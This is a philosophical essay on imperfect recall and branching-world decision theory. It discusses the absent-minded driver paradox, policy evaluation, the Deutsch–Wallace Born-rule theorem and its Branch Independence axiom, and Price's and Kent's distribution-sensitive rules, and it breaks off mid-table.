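Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

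If he can't randomise, he can either exit at every junction and get 0, or continue at every junction and get 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, his plan makes him equally likely to be at either one. Exiting now seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he wants to exit. But if he is a driver who exits, he would have left at the first junction, so this must be the first junction and he should continue. His judgment about what to do keeps changing even though his preferences haven't changed and he has learned nothing since leaving the bar, where he already knew that he would reach a junction.

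A coin lets him do better. Suppose he continues with probability c at each junction. He gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c², so the trip is worth

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

This is greatest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The conflict remains when he reaches a junction. Under this plan he reaches the second junction on two trips out of three, and the first on every trip, so Piccione and Rubinstein give him a credence of 3/5 in being at the first. If he now looks for the best c to use from here on, at this junction and any later one, he maximises

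3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c),

and the answer is c = 1/3. A driver who always followed that advice would average 1 per trip, no better than driving straight to the motel. The only rule that passes this test of recalculation, once his credence matches the rule itself, is to continue with probability 4/9, and it is worth about 1.19.

### What the driver controls at a junction

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver at a junction decides only what to do at that junction, so he should treat his behaviour at the other one as fixed.

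Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now has an expected value of 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first junction (a 1/3 chance of 4 and a 2/3 chance of 1) and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar.

We can see where the other calculation went wrong by giving each junction its own probability of continuing, c₁ and c₂. The trip is then worth 4c₁ − 3c₁c₂. This value changes at a rate of 4 − 3c₂ as c₁ increases, and at a rate of −3c₁ as c₂ increases. The driver has to use the same c at both junctions, so the best plan is the one where the two rates sum to zero, which means (4 − 3c) − 3c = 0, or c = 2/3.

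If the driver holds his choice at the other junction fixed, he weighs the same two effects. If he varies his choice at both junctions together, he counts the effect at the second junction twice, once when he imagines being at the first and again when he imagines being at the second. The double counting adds an extra −3c, so the equation becomes 4 − 9c = 0, which gives the worse solution c = 4/9.

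So the driver can use his credences about where he is to weigh the effect of changing one choice at one place, but he goes wrong if he uses them to average the value of a whole trip over the places where he might be.

A test that holds the other junction fixed can approve a bad plan. Suppose two copies each press left or right, and you want to maximise a prize that is 2 if both press right, 1 if both press left and 0 otherwise. If your copy is going to press left, you should press left too, so "both press left" passes the test even though "both press right" is twice as good. Piccione and Rubinstein make the same point with a decision-maker who forgets his first move, but they also prove that in problems like the driver's the best plan always passes. Another LessWrong post, *the absent minded driver*, adds that if the driver has no coin, no plan passes, although continuing at both junctions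 is the best he can do, and asks why he shouldn't just remember or recompute the best plan from the bar and carry it out.

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, blames the paradox on a model that violates the foundations of decision theory. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may reach the highway first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, they continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, for an expected payoff of 2. The real driver can't achieve that, for the same reason that two copies can't agree to take one vaccine each.

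In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) were not persuaded that the driver must regard his choice at the other junction as fixed. The critics had called control over that junction a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it is just as mysterious for a driver to think that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They had no firm view about how to resolve the paradox, but in the original paper they had called commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior".

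### Do location probabilities mean anything?

Both sides of this exchange used the driver's credence of 3/5, but it differs from a probability in Savage's theory, where the state of the world doesn't depend on what the agent does. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that "being at the second intersection" does depend on what the driver does, because he only gets there if he continued at the first. Several commenters on the LessWrong post concluded that he has to decide how to drive before he can work out where he probably is, so the probability can't help him decide.

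A more radical comment there is that "I am at the first junction and not the second" is not an event. An event should be either true or false of a whole trip, and on many trips the driver is at both junctions. "I am at one junction or the other" is a well-defined event, but the driver was already certain of it in the bar, so he has nothing to update on. This removes the conflict, but it seems too strong as a claim about language, because a driver at a junction can ask which one it is, and the question has a true answer.

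It is harder to say how confident he should be in that answer. Piccione and Rubinstein consider two rules. The first sets his confidence in each situation by how often it comes up in the long run. The second divides the probability of each trip equally among the stops on it. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a driver makes one stop or two, and all the stops look alike. At any stop, he should be 1/3 confident that he is on the short trip under the first rule, and 1/2 confident under the second.

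Now suppose someone at every stop offers him a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the short trip and loses $1 if he is on the long one. If he is 1/2 confident that he is on the short trip, he accepts each time. But he loses twice on the long trip, so he loses 45 cents per trip on average. If the bet were offered only once per trip, accepting it would earn him 5 cents on average. The odds he should accept depend on how often someone offers the bet, which isn't a fact about where he is.

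The same issue arises in later work by Milano and Perea, who offer two ways out of the driver's puzzle. In the first, the driver considers in advance which exits he might be too absent-minded to notice. His choice doesn't affect which exits he notices, so his plan and his later decision agree. But this changes the story, because the original driver notices every junction and only forgets it afterwards. The second keeps the original story and describes each possibility by both the route and the time. When the driver sees an exit, he rules out having already left at the first one. Bayesian updating then leads him to maximise (8c − 6c²)/(1 + c), which gives c ≈ 0.53. They argue that, in this model, only such updating protects him from accepting a series of bets that together guarantee a loss.

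A commenter in the LessWrong discussion derives the same formula but rejects it as a guide to driving. It gives the right odds for bets about the payoff if someone offers a separate bet at every junction. But its average counts a trip twice if the driver passes both junctions, even though the driver receives only one payoff. A driver who maximises this average earns less per trip than one who follows the plan made at the bar.

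| How the driver chooses | Probability of continuing | Average value of a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan from the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Best average over the junctions he visits | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Rule that survives recalculating both junctions together | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Best plan, recalculated once at a junction | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The counting also explains why the driver values the trip more at a junction than in the bar, even though he hasn't received good news. He values it at 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at a junction, so at a junction he would refuse an offer of 4/3 for the trip that he would have accepted an hour earlier. Trips on which he passes the first exit are worth more on average, and they contain two junctions rather than one, so they count twice in an average taken over junctions.

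Dai's original post predicted that the probability of being at a location would need "an instrumental meaning in an extended decision theory". These examples suggest that it measures how often a situation comes up when the agent follows a particular plan. That is enough to settle bets at each location and to check whether a single change would improve the plan. It cannot replace comparing plans, because the agent needs a plan to calculate it.

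### Evaluating whole policies

In the discussion with Dai, Nesov proposed comparing whole strategies rather than individual actions. Indexical uncertainty then becomes a constraint, because a strategy has to prescribe the same action in situations that the agent can't tell apart. An agent ranks each policy π by

U(π) = Σ P(w) × u(outcome of π in w),

where w ranges over possible worlds and the outcome covers everything that happens in w, to every copy and at every time. In the vaccine game, the worlds differ in which vaccine works. In the driver's problem they differ in how his coins land. Only one of these worlds is actual, so the usual argument for independence applies to them, and none of the probabilities is about which copy the agent is.

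Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of such problems, which John Isbell gave in 1957. The decision-maker is an organisation whose agents share the same interests but can't communicate, and it has to give them all the same instructions. The organisation would naturally judge the instructions by working out what happens when everyone follows them, rather than by asking what one agent should do given the probability of being that agent.

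Judging policies also explains why randomising can help without breaking the axiom. If the driver tosses one fair coin in the bar to decide between exiting at every junction and continuing at every junction, he gets a true mixture of the two plans. The mixture is worth 1/2, no more than the better plan, as independence requires. If he tosses a new coin at each junction, the trip is worth 1.25. He then has a chance of continuing and then exiting, which neither plan allows, so this isn't a mixture of the two. The player who randomises between X and Y gains in the same way.

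The method needs a ranking of global outcomes, which is easy in the examples so far because all the copies share a goal. Suppose instead that a button pays the original $100 and costs the clone $30, and each copy cares only about its own money. A copy that doesn't know which it is would press if 100p is greater than 30(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is the original, so the choice now depends on that probability. Dai's own theory, updateless decision theory, ranks whole policies and leaves out indexical terms such as "I" and "here". In the later exchange, Dai admitted that people plausibly do have indexical values, and that translating these into non-indexical ones may not be straightforward. Someone who expects to be copied can still decide beforehand how to weigh the original's $100 against the clone's $30, but independence does not determine the weights.

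Adding up value location by location ranks choices the same way as judging whole policies when what happens at each location depends only on the choice made there and the total value is the sum of the values at each location. Pressing X twice meets both conditions. Pressing Y twice fails the first, because one press can use up the other's prize. The vaccine game fails the second, because another dose of the same vaccine doesn't raise the chance that someone gets one that works. Expected utility over whole policies still gives a consistent answer in all of these cases.

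## The independence assumption inside the many-worlds derivation of probability

Because branches cannot affect each other, adding up value branch by branch is a mistake only if the total value isn't a sum of separate parts. A well-known argument by David Deutsch and David Wallace seems to rule this out. They claim to prove that a rational agent in a many-worlds universe multiplies the value of each branch by its Born weight and adds up the results. If they are right, the composer who wants a symphony in one branch and an opera in the other is irrational. But one of their axioms already assumes separability across branches.

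### What the theorem claims

In 1999 Deutsch asked how someone about to branch should choose between bets on a quantum measurement. He argued that the answer follows from the non-probabilistic part of quantum theory together with ordinary principles of rational choice. Wallace developed this argument into a formal proof, published in 2010 and in his 2012 book *The Emergent Multiverse*.

The agent in the proof knows that the many-worlds theory is true and knows the Born weight of every possible result, but she doesn't start by assuming that weights are probabilities. If her preferences satisfy Wallace's axioms, she prefers whichever bet has the larger value of

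w₁u(r₁) + w₂u(r₂) + … + wₙu(rₙ),

where u(rᵢ) is the utility of reward rᵢ and wᵢ is the total weight of the branches in which a successor receives it. This is the usual expected-utility formula with weights in place of probabilities.

The result is stronger than anything in ordinary decision theory. In Savage's theory, two people with the same evidence can disagree about the probability of rain tomorrow and both be rational. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, points out that Deutsch and Wallace let an agent value outcomes however she likes but allow her only one set of probabilities.

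Many-worlds theorists need a result of this kind. Every possible sequence of measurement outcomes occurs in some branch, so the theory by itself predicts little more than that anything can happen to a given observer. Without a reason to give more importance to high-weight branches, it's hard to see how an experiment could count as evidence for the theory.

### Equal weights

*Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005) gives a simple version of the argument for equal weights. Wallace never published the paper and warns readers not to assume that he still endorses it. An atom is about to split the world into two branches of equal weight, one in which it decays and one in which it doesn't. You can take a bet that pays $1,000 if it decays or a bet that pays $1,000 if it doesn't. You don't care about the atom itself. The machine that pays out also erases every trace of whether the atom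 decayed and which bet you took.

When the machine has finished, both bets have led to exactly the same universe. It contains one successor with $1,000 and one with nothing, in branches of equal weight, and there is no record of which branch had the decay. If you care only about having money to spend later, you have no reason to prefer either bet. For Deutsch and Wallace, treating the two results as equally probable means not minding which one your prize depends on.

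Wallace concludes that you should be indifferent between the bets even without the erasure, because neither successor minds whether it happens. This step goes from what each successor thinks about her own branch to what you should think about both branches together. It is the kind of step that the independence axiom is meant to justify, though it seems harmless here.

Symmetry is less useful for deriving probability in a one-world universe. A fair coin may be symmetrical, but it lands on one side, and that needs an explanation. Physicists usually appeal to chance or assume random starting conditions, so their explanation already assumes probability. When the world branches, both results occur, and they differ only in details that the agent doesn't care about.

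However, complete erasure would have to remove the records in the surrounding particles that keep the branches separate. Mandolesi argues that Wallace's formal proof relies both on records lasting and on agents being able to destroy them. In the 2005 paper, Wallace suspected that complete erasure is physically impossible but said that this doesn't matter, because the information spreads until nobody can recover it and the agent doesn't care which of the many possible microscopic arrangements results. That is a reasonable answer for someone who only wants money, but it relies even more heavily on what she is indifferent to.

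### Three quarters and one quarter

Now suppose that a particle will show "up" in branches with weight 3/4 and "down" in branches with weight 1/4, and that you get $1,000 if it shows "up". The symmetry argument doesn't apply directly, because exchanging the two results would change the weights.

Deutsch's solution is to divide the larger weight into pieces. Before anyone looks at the particle, a device links it to a second system that can be in any of four states, numbered 1 to 4. "Up" goes with states 1, 2 and 3, and "down" goes with state 4. In the notation of quantum theory, where the number in front of each state is its amplitude, the device makes this change:

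√(3/4) |up⟩ + √(1/4) |down⟩ → ½ |up, 1⟩ + ½ |up, 2⟩ + ½ |up, 3⟩ + ½ |down, 4⟩.

Each of the four parts on the right has a weight of (½)² = 1/4. Someone can now measure the particle by reading the number on the second system, since 1, 2 or 3 means "up" and 4 means "down". The four numbers have equal weights, so by symmetry each counts equally, and the bet is worth

¼u($1,000) + ¼u($1,000) + ¼u($1,000) + ¼u($0) = ¾u($1,000) + ¼u($0).

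It remains to show that the bet is worth the same if someone measures the particle directly, without the second system. Deutsch and Wallace assume this in their original arguments. They take a rational agent to be indifferent between two ways of measuring the same property of the same particle for the same prizes, which Wallace named Measurement Neutrality. Given this assumption, the method works for any weights that are fractions, and a further argument extends it to all other weights.

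Greaves shows that Measurement Neutrality rules out what she calls Egalitarianism, the view that an agent might care about all her successors equally because they are equally real. Many people find this view natural when they first hear about many worlds. Measurement Neutrality also seems obvious, because people don't normally care how a measuring device works as long as it does. But an egalitarian who thinks the direct measurement produces two successors will give "up" a value of 1/2. If the measurement goes through the second system, she will count four successors, three of whom see "up", and give it 3/4, so she can accept every step of the argument except the last.

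### Why not count the branches?

Wallace's later proof relies on an axiom called Branching Indifference for much of this. Under this axiom, an agent doesn't mind being split into more successors if they all get the reward she would have had anyway. The egalitarian rejects this axiom too, because extra successors in the "up" branch would make "up" count for more.

Counting branches gives inconsistent probabilities even in a universe where the number of branches is definite. Wallace imagines one in which branches have no weights. By the erasure argument, every branch from a split must then count equally. Suppose a coin splits the world into heads and tails, and a second coin then splits the heads branch in two. The first coin has two results, so heads has a probability of 1/2. Now suppose instead that a single event splits the world three ways, with heads in two branches and tails in one. Heads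 then has a probability of 2/3. But once the records are erased, both cases end with the same three branches, so a bet on heads should be worth the same in each.

Weights remove the contradiction. If the first coin gives heads and tails equal weight, the three branches have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, whereas an equal three-way split gives each branch 1/3. The two sets of weights describe different universes, so a bet on heads can be worth a different amount in each.

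Wallace argues that in quantum mechanics there is no definite number of branches to count. Greaves adds that a small change in the mathematical description used to pick out branches can change their number enormously while leaving the total weight of each result almost the same. She concludes that Egalitarianism is not a coherent policy. An egalitarian cannot find out how many successors would see "up", because there is no fact about it.

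Wallace also argues, in a passage that Mandolesi quotes, that preferences about branching as such would be "impossible to act on", because branching happens everywhere all the time and nobody controls it. The 2005 paper compares such preferences to a wish to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing you could do would bring you closer to satisfying that wish, so it's doubtful whether you really have it.

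Mandolesi objects that the failure of simple counting doesn't show that every measure sensitive to branching must fail. For instance, one could average the number of branches over a range of sensible levels of detail, or look only for a stable ratio between the number of branches with one reward and the number with another. He also finds the word "reward" ambiguous. If a reward is a sum of money, splitting an agent doesn't change her reward, but she might still care about the split. If a reward includes everything she cares about, she is by definition indifferent to anything that leaves it unchanged, but we can no longer assume that splitting her doesn't change it.

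He offers these measures only as sketches, and anyone developing one would have to deal with Wallace's two-coin example. If extra branching makes a result more important, the importance of heads today depends on how many coins people will flip in the heads branch tomorrow. Branching Indifference therefore seems fairly safe for an agent who cares only about what her successors receive, but it doesn't follow that she has to add up what they receive.

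### Weight as a measure of care

Greaves rejects the subjective uncertainty that Saunders and Wallace defend, because an agent who knows the whole quantum state has no further fact to be uncertain about. She thinks decision theory can do without that uncertainty. An agent in a one-world universe considers many possible successors because she doesn't know which one will be real, while an agent in a branching universe considers all of them because they will all be real and are all her future.

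On this account, the weight of a branch is a caring measure, which is how much the agent should care about her successor there. In Greaves's example, an agent must decide whether to sign a form before a measurement. If she signs, someone will force her "up" successor to eat olives, which she hates, and give her "down" successor chocolate. If she doesn't sign, nobody eats anything. Let the utilities be −1 for olives, 0 for nothing and 1 for chocolate, and suppose that "down" has a weight of 3/4. Signing is then worth 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so she should sign, because she cares three times as much about the successor who gets chocolate as about the one who gets olives. She doesn't think she is more likely to be the successor who gets chocolate, because she expects to have both successors.

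Wallace himself raises the reasonable question of why anyone should care in proportion to weight. He imagines a detector that displays the weight of your branch. Nothing that people normally value would depend on the reading. He answers that quantum mechanics doesn't allow such a detector. Branches have no exact boundaries, so "the weight of my branch" doesn't refer to anything, and only events described at some level of detail have weights. This rules out the detector, but it doesn't give a positive reason to care about weight.

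Greaves doesn't think there is a compelling proof. She thinks that without uncertainty, Measurement Neutrality has too little support to persuade someone who doubts the Born weights. She suggests accepting care in proportion to weight as a basic principle, much as people accept that they should care about their own future selves without being able to prove it to someone who doesn't. The theorem then illustrates that the principle is coherent. Kent (2013), in *One world versus many*, argues against this whole approach. He describes simple models of branching worlds in which the branches have weights that play no part in rational choice, and claims that coherent, rational strategies can violate some of Wallace's axioms.

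Accepting the caring measure doesn't settle how to combine the branches. Greaves argues that the standard axioms of decision theory are as reasonable for successors as for possibilities, and for her purposes she treats those axioms as uncontroversial. Her argument gives an agent good reason to take every successor into account. But a parent can care equally about two children and still hope that they don't both become lawyers. How much the parent cares about each child doesn't determine whether the value of one child's career depends on the other's.

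### Diachronic Consistency

In Wallace's proof, the rule for combining branches comes from an axiom he calls Diachronic Consistency. Suppose an act splits you into several successors, and there are two ways of continuing afterwards. If every successor thinks the first is at least as good as the second in her own branch, then you should think so too before the split. If at least one successor also strictly prefers the first, then you should strictly prefer it too.

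To state this formally, let ψ be the agent's state at the start and U the act that splits her. Let φᵢ be the part of the resulting quantum state that lies in branch i. V and V′ are the two ways of continuing, Vᵢ and V′ᵢ are what they amount to in branch i, and VU means "U, then V". The axiom has two clauses:

- If Vᵢ ≽ V′ᵢ for an agent in state φᵢ, for every branch i, then VU ≽ V′U for an agent in state ψ.
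- If, in addition, Vᵢ ≻ V′ᵢ for an agent in state φᵢ in at least one branch, then VU ≻ V′U for an agent in state ψ.

The sign ≻ means "strictly preferred to". Wallace leaves out any branch that is "null", which in effect means a branch with no weight.

The earlier example, with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, shows what the axiom does. After a direct measurement, the "up" successor is indifferent to being split into three, by Branching Indifference, and the "down" successor is indifferent because nothing changes for it. Diachronic Consistency then requires the agent to be indifferent before the measurement too, so a bet on the direct measurement is worth the same as a bet that produces four equal branches. As Mandolesi reconstructs it, the general proof uses the same method. It splits the branches of two different bets until their weights match, erases the remaining differences, and uses the axiom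 to conclude that the agent was indifferent to these changes from the start. Only the total weight of each reward therefore matters.

The axiom is also needed to show that more weight on a better prize is an improvement. We can compare a bet with weight 1/2 on $1,000 to a bet with weight 3/4 by dividing the world into branches with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both bets pay in the largest branch, only the 3/4 bet pays in one of the smaller branches, and neither pays in the other. The successor in the branch where only the 3/4 bet pays prefers that bet, and the other two are indifferent, so by the axiom the agent must prefer it before the split.

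### Branch Independence

Wallace, as quoted by Mandolesi, explains the axiom as ruling out "a conflict of interest between an agent and his future selves". That is a condition about time, but Mandolesi finds that the axiom also contains a condition unrelated to time.

To isolate the part about time, suppose that U doesn't split the agent. The axiom then requires only that she rank V and V′ the same way before U as after it. This already follows from State Supervenience, Wallace's assumption that preferences depend only on the final state of the world. Doing U and then V leads to the same final state whether the agent considers it before or after U, and the same is true of V′, so her ranking cannot change.

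Diachronic Consistency adds a condition that Mandolesi calls Branch Independence. It concerns an agent whose world has already divided, with a part φᵢ of the state φ in each branch. If Vᵢ ≽ V′ᵢ in every branch with nonzero weight, then V ≽ V′ for the whole state φ. If the preference is strict in at least one of those branches, it is also strict for φ.

This is separability across branches, in the form of Savage's sure-thing principle. If V and V′ differ in only one branch, the preference of the successor in that branch determines how they are ranked, whatever happens in the other branches.

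The composer's wishes for one successor depend on what the other writes, which directly violates this part of Wallace's axiom. The theorem assumes that rational agents don't have such preferences, so it doesn't show that the composer is irrational. According to Mandolesi, Wallace doesn't discuss this part of the axiom.

### Three bets

Mandolesi uses three bets to show what Branch Independence commits an agent to. Each involves measuring a particle for which "up" and "down" have equal weight.

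- Bet A pays $1,000 in the "up" branches and costs $100 in the "down" branches.
- Bet B pays $1,000 in the "up" branches and nothing in the "down" branches.
- Bet C is bet B, followed by bet A in the "down" branches only.

An agent who can afford to lose $100 may well prefer A to doing nothing. She doesn't need the Born rule for this, since the two results are symmetrical and she could gain much more than she could lose. After bet B, her "up" successor has $1,000, and nothing more will happen to her under either B or C. The "down" successor has nothing, and she goes on to play A under C but does nothing under B. If the "down" successor still prefers A to doing nothing, she prefers C to B while the "up" successor is indifferent, so the axiom requires the agent to prefer C to B.

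With Born weights, this is just what we'd expect.

| Bet | Weight with $1,000 | Weight with $0 | Weight with a $100 loss | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | $450 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | $500 |
| C | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | $725 |

The mean for C is ¾ × $1,000 − ¼ × $100 = $725. Moving from B to C costs some successors $100 but raises the weight of the branches with $1,000 from ½ to ¾.

But the agent can't justify this calculation yet, because the theorem is supposed to show that the weights matter. Without them, she can say only that B produces some branches with $1,000 and some with nothing, while C produces some with $1,000 and some with a loss. She has no reason to think that the set of branches with $1,000 is larger under C. If the size of that set means nothing, C has the same good result as B and a worse bad one, so she could sensibly prefer B. To prefer C, she has to believe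 that some measure of the branches exists and that the new $1,000 branches add to it. Mandolesi says that the theory doesn't require her to believe this before she accepts the Born rule.

The agent who only asks which results exist has trouble choosing, though. Quantum states tend to spread, so nearly every act leaves a tiny weight on nearly every possible result. Mandolesi himself notes that an agent who cannot ignore small weights may end up indifferent between all her options. To make decisions at all, she probably needs some measure, and Born weight is the obvious candidate.

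An agent can accept the Born weights and still violate Branch Independence. Suppose she thinks each additional bit of weight on the $1,000 prize matters less than the last. She values a bet at √g − l, where g is the total weight of the branches with $1,000 and l is that of the branches with a $100 loss. Doing nothing is worth 0 to her, A is worth 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21, B is worth 0.71 and C is worth 0.87 − 0.25 = 0.62. She prefers A to doing nothing, but she also prefers B to C.

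Her preferences form a consistent ordering and depend only on how things end up. They change smoothly with the weights and stay the same when a successor splits with no change in reward. She therefore satisfies all of Wallace's conditions on preference except Diachronic Consistency, so that axiom is what makes value proportional to weight, just as the independence axiom makes ordinary utility linear in the probabilities.

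### Does Wallace's defence support independence?

The agent who prefers B to C seems to face the conflict that Wallace wants to avoid. If her "down" successor looks only at her own branch, she will prefer A to doing nothing and take it, even though the agent hoped beforehand that she wouldn't. Peter Hammond used similar reasoning about how an agent follows a plan through a series of choices to argue for independence in ordinary lotteries.

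However, the conflict arises only because we assumed that the successor considers her own branch alone. Suppose she cares about the whole universe, as the agent did. When the "up" successor gets $1,000, letting the "down" successor play A lowers the value of the whole from 0.71 to 0.62, so the agent wants her to refuse. If the "up" successor were going to get nothing, playing A would raise the value from 0 to 0.25, so the agent would want her to accept. A "down" successor who knows the arrangements will agree in both cases, so she and the agent never conflict.

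Wallace's axioms exclude this successor, because they require her ranking of A against doing nothing to depend on the state of her own branch and not on what the other successor gets. Her memory of the arrangements is part of her branch, but it can't affect her ranking either, because Wallace also assumes that preferences depend only on the final state and that agents don't mind erasing records of this kind. The wish for harmony between an agent and her successors is a good reason for them to have the same values, but not for those values to be separable. Mandolesi is right that Wallace's explanation covers only the part of the axiom that concerns time.

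Wallace's argument that some preferences are impossible to act on doesn't help much here either. He used it to defend Branching Indifference, and it is strongest against someone who wants to maximise the number of her successors, because that number has no definite value. The agent who prefers B to C can act on her preference by declining to play A. She can't observe the other branch, but she knows how the bets work and what the weights are, so she knows what her other successor has received. The argument is stronger in large, complicated cases, because nobody could work out what all of her successors are doing, and someone who cared about all of them together would have to ignore most of them most of the time. That makes separability a useful approximation, but it doesn't show that rationality requires it.

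Wallace gives a better defence in the 2005 paper, using a condition called Dominance. If two futures differ only in that one gives an extra reward in some branch, that future is better. He argues that an agent who cares about her successors should prefer a bet that benefits every one of them at least as much as the alternative does. This is plausible, but it doesn't require anyone to prefer C to B, because C leaves some successors $100 worse off than any successor of B. Those successors would agree to C only before they had lost the second bet. Wallace also concedes that someone who wants variety among her successors may reject even Dominance, though he thinks the examples are too contrived to affect ordinary decisions.

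## Caring how goods are spread across branches

The agent who preferred bet B to bet C in the last section accepted that Born weights matter, but she didn't add up the value of her branches. Although her formula served only to break one axiom, Price thinks people would have a reason to choose as she did. Someone who decides for a group, such as a parent making a will, often cares about who gets what as well as about the total, and an agent who is about to branch is deciding for a group of successors.

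### A new thing to have preferences about

When the world branches, the distribution of prizes across branches is real. Some successors do well and others badly, and the agent's choice affects the gap between their outcomes. Price holds that an agent may care about anything real, so she can care about the whole distribution, much as a citizen can care about the distribution of income in her country.

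A defender of the Deutsch–Wallace theorem could reply that decision theory has always left out some possible agents, such as someone who only wants something or other to happen tomorrow and so has no use for expected utility, and that nobody counts this against the theory. Perhaps the theorem covers everyone who cares about what happens in individual branches, and we can ignore the few who don't. Price answers that the Deutsch–Wallace rule is itself a ranking of whole universes. If someone cares about every successor but ranks whole universes differently, rationality requires her to act on her own ranking. He adds that the proof also relies on attitudes to whole universes, because it requires an agent to rank two acts equally if they lead to the same global state.

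This shows only that such an agent is possible. A person could also want the wave function to have a pretty shape, but few of us would base our decisions on that. Price's examples are more persuasive because they start from ordinary concern for people.

### The shark bite and the seven children

Price calls the shark-bite case Legless at Bondi. In the version with a legless twin, the staff hand the twin the consent form on which "he" accepted the risk of ending up legless. Price's discomfort remains even if he is certain to be the twin with legs. He compares the case to that of a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. Most people think this would be terribly wrong, although five lives add up to more than one. He objects more generally that a weighted sum always allows small gains to others to make up for a large loss to one individual.

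Price suggests three principles that might appeal to an agent who is about to branch. She might refuse to let any successor fall below a baseline for the sake of modest benefits to the rest. She might mind unequal bad luck more than unequal good luck, and so play lotteries, accepting a trivial loss for most successors so that one is certain to win the jackpot. Or she might prefer fewer successors with better lives, as in "quantum Russian roulette", where a gambler survives only in the branches in which he wins. These principles can conflict, and Price doesn't claim to have combined them into a single policy.

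An agent who gives the legless twin's life a low enough utility will refuse the operation and still maximise a weighted sum of utilities across branches, so the shark bite case alone is not evidence against adding utilities up.

Price's other example is harder to accommodate. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the last. Under the unequal will, no child is worse off and six are better off. Price says many people would still think this will worse because it is unjust.

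Separability fails in this case. The same parent presumably thinks it best if all seven children get $1,100. So raising the shares of the six from $1,000 to $1,100 is a mistake if the last child gets $1,000, but an improvement if the last child gets $1,100. The bequest also counts against dominance, the more basic condition that a change is better if it benefits some people and harms nobody. Price needs only separability to fail, and someone can reject separability while keeping dominance.

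It is also his most doubtful example. The parent gives up $600 by choosing the equal will, though the extra money would have harmed no one. A common reason to choose it is that the last child will find out and feel slighted, but successors in separate branches never meet, and the agent can count any resentment as part of the outcome in that branch. Anyone who still prefers the equal distribution must think inequality is bad even when it is bad for nobody.

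### Three rules

Kent turns attitudes like these into exact rules. To avoid the complications of quantum mechanics, he imagines a universe containing a machine with a red button. Pressing the button deletes the universe and creates several successor universes, which differ only in the number that the machine prints on a tape. The inhabitants bet on the number, knowing that a bet really divides goods among their successors. Write Uᵢ for the utility of the successor who sees the number i, and pᵢ for the weight of that branch. Kent's alternatives to maximising the Born-weighted sum, Σ pᵢUᵢ, include:

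- The worst-off rule: compare the lowest Uᵢ in each bet. If these are equal, prefer the bet with less weight on the lowest value, then compare the next lowest, and so on.
- The best-off rule: the mirror image, for someone who wants the best possible version of herself to exist somewhere and takes little interest in mediocre ones.
- The percentile rule: list the successors from worst off to best off and add up their weights in that order. The value of the bet is the utility of the successor at whom the running total reaches x%. At x = 50, this is the median.

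Kent calls someone who follows the worst-off rule a "Price-Rawlsian", after Price and the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.

Kent notes that the worst-off and best-off rules violate continuity. With his tie-breaks, however, they satisfy independence. An agent following the worst-off rule finds the lowest utility at which two bets differ in weight, and prefers the bet with less weight there. Adding the same successors to both bets doesn't change where they differ or which one has less weight there. So an agent can refuse every trade-off between her successors and still treat branches as separable. Protecting the worst off is also different from wanting equality. The same agent would leave $1,100 to six of the children, because the smallest share is $1,000 under either will and fewer children receive it under the unequal one.

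### Can a different utility function do the same work?

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, replies that Price's agent either violates continuity or is no exception to the Born rule. If she is willing to make some trade-offs, she can assign suffering a far larger negative utility and good fortune a smaller positive one, then maximise the weighted sum as before. Wallace's theory allows this, although he doesn't feel inclined to weight suffering so heavily himself.

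If she refuses every trade-off, her preferences violate continuity. She would rather have a good outcome for certain than a better one with any weight, however small, on a dire punishment. Wallace objects that discontinuous preferences would require an agent to make arbitrarily precise distinctions between acts, which no physical agent can do. Such preferences are also hard to act on, because nearly every act puts a little weight on nearly every disaster, so the worst-off successor will be in much the same position whatever she does. Kent accepts that his worst-off and best-off agents may find it hard to work out what to do. He points out that tiny weights also cause problems for adding up, since a branch with weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰ lowers the weighted sum by 100,000.

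Wallace concedes that continuity does little in his proof except rule out infinite and infinitesimal utilities, and that the Born rule could be extended to someone for whom a punishment is infinitely bad. This is a good answer to an agent who follows the worst-off rule, because her preferences are separable. It doesn't help with rules that violate independence, since no assignment of finite or infinite utilities to successors will reproduce those rules.

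### A reversal under the percentile rule

Suppose the world has split into two branches of equal weight. In the second branch, the agent can choose either a sure 5 units of utility or a further even split that leaves one successor with 0 and another with 12. She judges options by the 30th percentile of utility.

| | Second branch alone | With 20 in the first branch |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | 5 (all the weight) | 5 (weight 1/2), 20 (weight 1/2) |
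| 30th percentile | 5 | 5 |
| Further split | 0 (weight 1/2), 12 (weight 1/2) | 0 (weight 1/4), 12 (weight 1/4), 20 (weight 1/2) |
| 30th percentile | 0 | 12 |

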